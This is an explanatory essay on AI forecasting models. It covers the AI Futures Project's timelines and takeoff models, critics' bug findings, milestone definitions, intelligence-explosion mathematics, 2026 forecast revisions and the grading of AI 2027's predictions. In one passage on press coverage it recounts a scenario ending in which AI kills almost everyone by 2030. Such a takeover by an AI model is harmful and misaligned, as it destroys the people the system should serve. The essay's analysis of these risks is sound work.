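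Later evidence suggests that a smooth curve may be wrong even at short horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's starting point of 15 minutes is within the range where difficulty barely rose, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons around then may have come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI.

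On the nanosecond example, the AI Futures Project says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argues that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve. By this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. That removes the absurd result, but the end date still depends on T0, the first doubling time, and a, the fraction by which each later doubling time shrinks. If a were 5% instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 7.5 years, and if it were 20%, after less than two.

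### The mistakes and their effect

The most consequential error titotal found was in how the model represented AI's help with research. When run backwards to 2022, the model had AI progressing at about 0.6 times its normal speed. This number should not fall below 1, because researchers without AI tools work at their normal speed.

The cause was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic progress. Lifland's median values had AI multiplying that speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the SC arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The published model therefore greatly overstated AI's effect long before the SC arrived. Fixing the bug alone made the median date nine months later. It also made the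 faster curve fit the past data much better, which the AI Futures Project admits was largely luck.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a larger correction. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model so that research became harder as software improved, and he made several smaller changes. The trend-extension method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the increasing difficulty of research accounted for 13 of those 18 months. Lifland also replaced the fixed 10% figure with a range and let the faster curve begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon. titotal found that last change baffling, because a delayed start meant giving up the recent speed-up as evidence. Lifland made it because he thought the argument about general skills was stronger for longer tasks.

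The corrections from both critics moved the median forecast to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. It also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the next model.

The graph also had a bug that made its curve rise too quickly in 2025. The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but pointed out that new AI models would have looked even more impressive against the forecasting model's actual, slower curve, so the mistake had understated its case. That fairly answers the suspicion of exaggeration, but readers were still judging the forecast by a curve it hadn't produced.

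### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theory and a good fit to data, and didn't offer an alternative because it would probably be just as shaky. Better, in titotal's view, to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project replies that everyone who plans ahead already relies on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting that lawyers will still be in demand years after they graduate, even if they refuse to put a number on it. It argues that since "the alternative to modeling is vibes", an explicit model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that it also lets critics find specific mistakes. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third party's reply to titotal, takes a similar position. Its author distrusted the faster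 curve enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code, but thought titotal was much too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

The history of this model supports that defence to some extent. Johnson and titotal could find errors that shifted the forecast by more than two years because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code and numbers. They couldn't have checked an intuitive guess in the same way. But errors that large also show that the original date deserved little weight. titotal also objected, more narrowly, that the graphs and simulations made guesses look like measurements, and a general defence of modelling doesn't answer that objection. The AI Futures Project has since added to this forecast the same note about intuitive judgement that appears on the takeoff forecast.

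### Five years later

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released its replacement model and explained why the forecast date for the superhuman coder was now so much later. With median values and the faster curve, the old model gave a date of January 2027, compared with December 2031 in the new model.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC | 2 years |
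| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year delay is that AI's help now grows more slowly on the way to the superhuman coder. About half of this slower growth comes from the bug, and the rest comes from a more cautious choice of method.

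The other is the treatment of diminishing returns, which Lifland had begun to correct in May. In the original model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But if each improvement is harder than the last, the speedup wears off. Suppose a company's research effort grows by half every year, and AI then doubles it permanently. The company's cumulative research will gradually approach twice what it would have been without AI. Since a quantity growing by half each year takes about 1.7 years to double, the company never gets more than about 1.7 years ahead of where it would have been. In the original model, its lead in software would have grown by another year every year.

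The change in the last row of the table corrects a related omission. In the old model, software progress depended only on labour, so automated programmers could speed it up without more chips to run their experiments.

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model's median values implied. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The revised model still has time horizons growing at an accelerating rate, but each doubling now takes a median of 8% less time than the last, instead of 10%.

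The size of the shift also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The old date under exponential growth was September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years. Lifland's personal forecast had been 2030, later than the date from either method, because he expected the models to be missing things that would mostly cause delays. He now thinks that forecast was closer to the truth than his models' dates.

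## The AI Futures Model and the speed of progress after full automation

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also replaced AI 2027's separate takeoff forecast, so the same equations now cover progress from today's AI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo considers it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates, because few people have worked on takeoff speed and nobody understands it well.

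### Five milestones in place of AGI

The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term AGI because people define it so differently. It still uses the term to refer loosely to a group of milestones, as in "AGI timelines", but it forecasts five milestones that are defined more precisely.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Computing power it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff | 5% of the company's |
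| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Qualify as an AC, and match a staff of researchers who all have the best one's research taste | A further 1% for research taste |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Lead the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median | Same as a SAR |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of America's AI computing power for any tenth of the jobs in its test |
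| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No limit given |

AC and SAR are easier to reach than their 2025 counterparts because the new definitions drop the requirements for speed and numbers that Kokotajlo and Lifland had set. An AC only has to keep the company progressing as fast as it would with human programmers who had no AI tools. Measuring takeoff from an easier milestone makes it longer, as it did when Ana made her first milestone easier.

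TED-AI is the closest of the five to AGI. An AI qualifies if, sent back to the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to automate the jobs all at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be efficient enough to meet the limit in the table.

This test is looser than the description of TED-AI. Most remote workers aren't top experts, so an AI that only matched the people who now do each job could arguably pass and still be worse than the best lawyers and chemists. Ryan Greenblatt had already used the term in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. He later avoided this problem by clarifying that an employer should strictly prefer the AI to any human expert, setting aside narrow job-specific experience in fields such as mechanical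 engineering.

The test for ASI uses the same 95% of remote jobs but does set a level of quality. The AI has to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. "The median professional" here means the median of everyone who took the SAT, if they had all trained for the job. The AI Futures Project chose this group because real professions differ in size and in how selective they are. This helps with the earlier problem that an AI translator could count as superintelligent with only a small lead over the best human, because training ordinary test-takers as translators would lower the median and so increase the lead the AI needs.

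The test also allows an ASI to fail at one remote job in twenty, although Lifland speaks of "every cognitive task" in the AXRP interview.

### Nine standard deviations above the median

"Twice as far" needs a unit. The 2025 definition of SIAR described the gap in two ways that didn't match, and the new one uses standard deviations instead. To place an AI on this scale, one finds the percentage of researchers it outperforms, then looks up how many standard deviations above the median that percentage is on a normal curve. Writing s for the result, an AI becomes a SIAR when

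s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is three times as far above the median human researcher at a company as the company's best researcher is. If the company has 1,000 researchers, its best one is at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a SIAR would be 9.3 standard deviations above it.

On a normal curve, only about one researcher in 10^20 would be 9.3 standard deviations above the mean, and 10^20 is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. The AI Futures Project therefore asks us to imagine an unlimited number of researchers produced by the same process, for example on parallel Earths. But a normal curve that describes 1,000 real people well may be badly wrong about someone so exceptional.

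The model makes the number more meaningful by converting it into the value of the experiments a researcher chooses. Lifland's median estimate in December 2025 was that the best of 1,000 researchers gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies this value by the same factor, about 1.5. A SIAR would then get about 51 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher and 14 times as much as the best. In principle, someone could check this by giving the AI and the best researcher equal computing power and comparing their progress.

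A survey of 12 people is consistent with a constant factor within the human range. There is no comparable data beyond that range, and the factor must eventually shrink. If the best possible experiment were only five times as valuable as the one the top researcher would choose, no AI could reach a 14-fold lead. The model includes a limit on taste, but where that limit lies is another guess.

The threshold also depends on company size, because the best member of a larger group is usually better. The table uses the same factor per standard deviation for every company.

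| Researchers at the company | Best researcher, standard deviations above the median | SIAR, standard deviations above the median | Value of a SIAR's experiments compared with the median researcher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 19 times |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 51 times |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | About 110 times |

The same AI could therefore be a SIAR at a small company and fall well short at a large one.

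### One loop in three stages

Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its core is a loop of three relationships:

Effective compute = training computation × software efficiency

Research effort = research taste × experiments completed

Growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

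Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. If two companies can each run 100 experiments a month, the one with better taste will make more progress. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. More effective compute gives a company an AI that codes better and has better taste. This increases research effort, which leads to more efficient software.

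The first stage ends with the automated coder. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105%, because one that levelled off at 100% would never reach full automation. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

In the AI Futures Model, each extra programmer helps less than the last, because people and AIs working in parallel get in each other's way. Having 100 times as many programmers is worth about as much as having the original ones work 10 times as fast. The limited supply of chips for experiments also constrains progress.

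Research taste therefore matters more in the second stage, from AC to SAR. This stage is short if the first AC already has good taste, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding speeds up research a lot. In the model, AI replaces the human researchers who have worse taste than it does, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and faster once AI has better taste than most of the staff. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches the median researcher's taste when it makes coding about ten times as fast, which he thinks is "about right". He would prefer to forecast from measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, but good studies of this are rare.

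In the third stage, AI does all the research. The simulations range from reaching ASI a few months after SAR to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out, after which the company needs many more chips to reach ASI.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Takeoff is fastest when each improvement shortens the wait for the next one. The AI Futures Project measures this with b, the ratio of each doubling time of the research speedup to the one before it. If the speedup takes ten months to double and then seven months to double again, b is 0.7.

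In the 2025 takeoff model, b depends on r, which here is the number of times the research speedup doubles when total research doubles. As in Davidson's model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, done twice as fast:

b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The 2025 model used two values of r. Judging by the human-only times and speedups in the 2025 forecast, r is 2.77 between SAR and SIAR and 1.56 between SIAR and ASI, where research has become harder. An r of 2.77 means each doubling requires 1.28 times as much research as the last, and halving 1.28 gives a b of 0.64. With an r of 1.56, each doubling requires 1.56 times as much research as the last, so b is 0.78.

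If b stays below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as on the faster curve for time horizons. If the first doubling takes time D, all the doublings together take D/(1 − b). The table shows this total for a first doubling that takes one year.

| b | Years to a 32-fold increase (5 doublings) | Years to a 1,024-fold increase (10 doublings) | Years for all later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
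| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.64 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Never |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | Never |

Nothing can double infinitely many times, and progress would slow as AI approached whatever the limits of intelligence are. The AI Futures Project ignores those limits when it calculates b, because in its simulations they usually don't delay ASI by much. The lowest possible b in the model is 0.5. At that value, ideas would never become harder to find, so doubling the speed of research would halve the time to the next doubling.

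The new model has no single r, because it separates coding, research taste and computing power. The AI Futures Project instead considers what would happen after full automation if only taste improved. If doublings would still get shorter, it calls the result a "taste-only singularity". This depends on two numbers, given here at their median values:

- AI's research taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, or about once every four doublings.
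- β is 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency requires 2^0.315 times as much research effort as the last, an increase of 24%.

By the time taste has doubled, doubling software efficiency again takes 2.4 times as much effort. The company has only twice as much research effort available, so progress takes 2.4 ÷ 2, or 1.2, times as long. The formula is b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which is the old formula with an r of about 0.79.

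The change from about 0.7 to 1.2 comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated r from their guess about how long people alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR. For the new model, the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. This is better evidence than that guess, but it assumes that AI's research taste improves at a similar pace, and there is no long record of research taste itself.

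The median is also close to the dividing line of b = 1, and would reach it if taste improved 27% faster for the same growth in effective compute. Because the inputs are uncertain, the simulations fall on both sides of the line. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of all simulations, b is below 0.7, which makes them at least as explosive as the 2025 model's median case.

### The chances of a fast takeoff

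Progress continues even when b is above 1, because b covers only improvements in taste. The company keeps buying chips, and automated coding still helps a little. With Lifland's values, the model gives a median of roughly five years from AC to ASI.

The 2025 takeoff model had no growth in computing power, so its results were closer to all or nothing. The new model gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. It still gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to ASI is at least as fast as the 2025 median. (The match with the other 38% appears to be a coincidence.)

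Lifland then adjusts the model's results to get his overall forecast.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's values | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland therefore gives a 30% chance to a takeoff of one to three years, compared with 17% in the model, but hardly changes the chance of anything faster. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on the supply of chips. Designing better chips and building factories takes longer than improving software, so this would rarely matter in a takeoff of a few months. If software alone isn't enough for a fast takeoff, though, AI would have time to help with hardware. He also thinks that a company with a vast AI workforce would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He expects that unknown mistakes in the model, on balance, make its predicted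 takeoffs too fast, but he gives them less weight.

Kokotajlo makes similar adjustments, but he isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated, as Lifland expects. In the model, they are correlated. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the 2025 model's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the AI Futures Project deliberately linked the parameters for coding and taste, so an AI that improves quickly at one usually improves quickly at the other.

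Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast. If companies don't automate coding until the 2040s, they will have accumulated huge numbers of chips by then. The first methods to succeed would probably also use computing power inefficiently, leaving many easy improvements for AI to find. This is a reasonable objection to treating slow progress now as evidence of a slow takeoff later. He doesn't expect much evidence about takeoff speed in the year after the model's release, and thinks that how forecasters build their models matters more at this stage than the values they put into them.

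### Two simpler models of AI research

Davidson and Houlden studied the same feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* "Software intelligence explosion" means much the same as "software-only singularity" in Davidson's earlier report. They estimate software progress mainly from the fall in the computation needed to match an old result, and adjust the estimate upwards for new abilities. They express the gains as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel.

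The AI Futures Project thinks the quality of research taste is a more natural measure. Adding 10,000 average researchers may do little for a company that is already waiting for chips, but choosing better experiments gets more out of every chip. The project also points out that its model includes growth in computing power. Davidson and Houlden's approach has the advantage that researchers have measured trends in efficiency for years, while estimates of research taste still depend heavily on small surveys and comparisons with other skills.

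Putting Davidson's more recent estimate of 1.2 for r into the formula gives a b of 0.89, so each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. That is slower than in the 2025 takeoff model, but the new model's median b is above 1, which means each doubling takes longer than the last. The two estimates of r measure somewhat different things, and both are uncertain enough that they don't clearly contradict each other.

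When doublings keep getting faster, the size of the explosion depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, he called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and agreed that his simulation should have used a much wider range, which would have given more probability to very large explosions. The date of ASI in the AI Futures Model depends less on this estimate, but the estimate would affect how far AI improves afterwards.

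Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. It treats AI research as a collection of tasks and always uses the smallest boost in Davidson's model, so automating a share f of the tasks multiplies the labour on the rest by only 1/(1 − f). In the model, f never reaches 100%, and AI can't make up for a shortage of labour on one task by doing more of another.

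Even with these cautious assumptions, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. According to METR, current trends could therefore produce extremely powerful AI without the superhuman taste that drives the fastest results in the AI Futures Model. But Kwa's model doesn't cover the period from SAR to ASI, so it isn't evidence for or against Lifland's takeoff probabilities. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and calls its inputs educated guesses.

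His range for β, 0.3 to 1, is more informative here, and the AI Futures Model's median of 0.315 is close to the bottom of it. If β were 0.6 and taste improved at the same rate, b would be 2.7 instead of 1.2, and a takeoff driven by taste alone would quickly stall. The two models don't use β in exactly the same way, but the AI Futures Project also describes its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find as fairly aggressive. Its lower forecast for taste partly offsets that optimism.

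### Chips, training runs and other professions

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. The AI Futures Model covers only the software loop. It includes the chips a company would buy anyway, but in the model AI doesn't design better chips, run the factories that make them, or expand the economy that pays for them. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff within ten years.

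In August 2026 one of its forecasters dealt with this by setting a maximum length for takeoff. Each simulation drew the maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The numbers are rough, but setting a maximum lets a forecaster correct for a missing process without modelling it.

The model also leaves out some delays. It assumes that a shortage of computing power holds experiments back, but some experiments take weeks no matter how many chips a company has. Kokotajlo wanted to look into these delays after the December release.

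The August 2026 version added a delay for the time it takes to train a new model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it. In reality, the company has to train a model with the algorithm before that model can help with further research. Suppose doublings would otherwise take 4 months, then 2.8, then 2, then 1.4, and a training run takes 2 months. By the fourth doubling, AI would be finding improvements faster than the company could build them into a new model. Adding training time made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have missed other similar delays.

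After seeing early results from a new test of research taste, Lifland changed two inputs in the opposite direction. He increased his estimated rate of improvement in AI's taste by about a tenth, and raised his ratio between the best and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. With the rest of the formula unchanged, this would lower his median b from 1.2 to about 1.07, so each doubling would still take longer than the last, but only slightly.

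Another weakness of the TED-AI and ASI forecasts is that the model simulates only AI research, so it has to estimate an AI's ability in law, medicine or management from its ability as a researcher. The AI Futures Project says it calculates these general milestones "very roughly". It places TED-AI a certain number of jumps above SAR, where one jump is the gap in research taste between the median researcher and the best.

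With Lifland's December values, each jump takes about 200 times as much effective compute. If TED-AI is two jumps above SAR instead of one, the company needs almost 40,000 times as much to get there. The number of jumps depends on how well research skill carries over to other work, which was also a guess in the 2025 forecast.

Counting upwards from SAR also assumes that AI will master AI research before it can do most other remote jobs. Greenblatt expects this order too, because a TED-AI has to overcome every remaining weakness, such as poor vision. The order could be reversed if many office jobs need less judgement than choosing a good experiment. An AI could then pass the 95% test while the best human researchers were still ahead of it, and the model would put TED-AI's arrival too late.

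## New estimates in 2026 and the scoring of AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since it released the new model. Its members moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. By then, enough time had passed to compare AI 2027's first predictions with events.

### The dates through 2026

These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates, including their own adjustments to the model's results.

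| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AC | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, AC | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early or mid-2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | November 2028 | Little change | Little change |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that both TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier. A reader's comment on the project's August post quotes the November 2028 date from Kokotajlo's forecast page. His August date for AC is an estimate. The same comment gives a median of October 2027 for the method he weighted most heavily. His other methods gave similar dates, and he made only small adjustments.

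The forecasts moved in April mainly because AI was improving quickly at coding. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024. In response to these measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an AC needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, but no measurement can yet confirm that judgement.

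Lifland still thought an AC would need a horizon of 125 years. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's April post, he calculated that putting this requirement into Kokotajlo's version of the model delays AC by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because the curve is so steep by then.

Any ASI would also count as a TED-AI, so their medians for superintelligence can't be earlier than their medians for TED-AI, which in January were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. In February, Kokotajlo expected takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, to last about one year, and Lifland expected about two. Adding two years to Lifland's median for AC gives a date in 2034, earlier than his median for TED-AI, which is another example of why medians shouldn't be added.

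Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland about takeoff comes from one parameter, the rate at which AI's research taste improves. If Kokotajlo used Lifland's value and changed nothing else, his estimate of takeoff length would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty. In December, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Brendan Halstead, who added a forecast in August, gave AC a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His results from the model were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was too confident.

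The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as one of several reactions to a new METR report. Later that month, Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo also put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Patel does not specify whether 2027 is Kokotajlo's median or only his most likely year.

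### What newspapers got wrong in January

The AI Futures Project said that newspapers made two other errors in January, besides confusing these two kinds of date. Some articles implied that its members had been confident that AGI or superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Others reported the default result on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site then used Lifland's settings.

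The Inc. article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) has several of these problems. It claims that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now forecasts superintelligence in 2034. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills almost everyone by 2030 in only one of the two endings. The 2034 date probably came from the website's default settings.

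Other outlets reported the same revision with a different date or milestone. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030 as the new date. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described a delay to an earlier milestone, AI that can code autonomously.

A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 when AI 2027 came out to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of about three and a half years. Subtracting the scenario's year from Inc's date instead gives a delay of seven years. The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

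Its own record of past forecasts has a milder version of the problem. It lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. But the 2018 date is a rough inference from his forecast of when machines would match human intelligence, the 2020 date was for a "point of no return", and a 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The overall change is too large to be explained by different definitions, but they might explain changes of a year or two.

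Headlines can also mislead by reporting only the early end of a range. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, a claim that a forecaster whose median is 2035 could agree with.

### From time horizons to coding speed

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project used only time horizons to estimate when AC would arrive, so its forecast depended heavily on the disputed shape of the time-horizon curve. In the note on his simpler model for METR, Kwa points out that changing the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

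Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because METR has to build longer tasks and pay people to do them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring them by 2027, when forecasters would most want to know whether the curve was rising sharply. The longest 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, doubling about every four months, although METR revised its tasks in between.

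In August the AI Futures Project adopted the method Kokotajlo had preferred in December, which is to extrapolate the coding speedup. The coding speedup is how many times faster a company's programmers code with AI, and it is higher than the research speedup.

In the simple version, the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves AI's contribution, since a speedup of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimates that the speedup is now 2, that AI's contribution doubles every 5 months, and that an AC corresponds to a speedup of 20. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

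Months to AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model's median with this method is about seven months earlier, probably because the full model lets AI's contribution double faster as coding approaches full automation.

The table shows the number of months to a speedup of 20 under other assumptions.

| Speedup today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
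|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The final level matters less. The full model's median speedup at AC is 32, and using that figure would add only three or four months to the simple calculation's date. Forecasters who disagree about the coding speedup required for an AC will therefore still give similar dates, whereas a similar disagreement about the required time horizon could move the date by years.

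However, a 20-fold speedup doesn't prove that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, coding would be 20 times as fast, but it would stop if the people left. One reader raised a similar objection, asking for evidence that AI can work independently. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup is a reasonable guide to how much is left to automate. That may be right, but the last few per cent could be the hardest.

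It may be impossible to tell exactly when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A reader pointed out that no company faces that choice. The project acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea.

### How good the evidence for a speedup of 2 is

Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between controlled studies, which found little speedup, and surveys, which found a lot. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks that result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

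Staff at Anthropic reported an average speedup of 4x in April 2026. They use the newest models every day, so their true speedup may be larger than that of METR's volunteers, but they estimated it themselves and work for the company that makes the models. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for all labour in AI research, which suggests a somewhat higher figure for coding alone.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In Anthropic's surveys, the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

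The AI Futures Project argues that employees' optimism would distort the trend only if it had grown over time. But the earlier figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. The result is also sensitive to the small starting value. If the initial speedup had really been 1.5 instead of 1.25, AI's contribution would have doubled every 2.7 months, about a third more slowly.

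### Revenue and three matching dates

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it reached AC, then estimate when a model will reach the corresponding score. They expect revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

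Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than how capable the AI is. A developer could earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips, or less if competitors cut their prices. One reader considered revenue the least reliable of the three methods, because companies can keep signing contracts for AI that isn't improving.

The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. His added confidence is partly justified, because he chose the parameters before seeing the results. But the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power. The people who chose the parameters for all three also already had dates in mind, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that this may have subconsciously biased their choices. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before he set his values for the coding speedup.

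### How the AI Futures Project grades its scenario

AI 2027 includes numerical predictions for dates that have now passed. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared 15 of them with what happened.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
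| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The project converts each quantitative result into a pace, where 100% means events are moving as fast as in the scenario. For example, the valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months in the scenario but six months in reality, which is a pace of roughly a third.

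The February result was a pace of about 65%, but this depends on how the project combines the measures. Because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, the project averages within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Some of the individual scores are also hard to interpret. The 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve on the team's graph. The research speedup scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. The low score therefore reflects the original estimate more than how fast the speedup has grown.

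In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase since February doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench was one of the clearest misses in February, so leaving it out probably raised the estimate.

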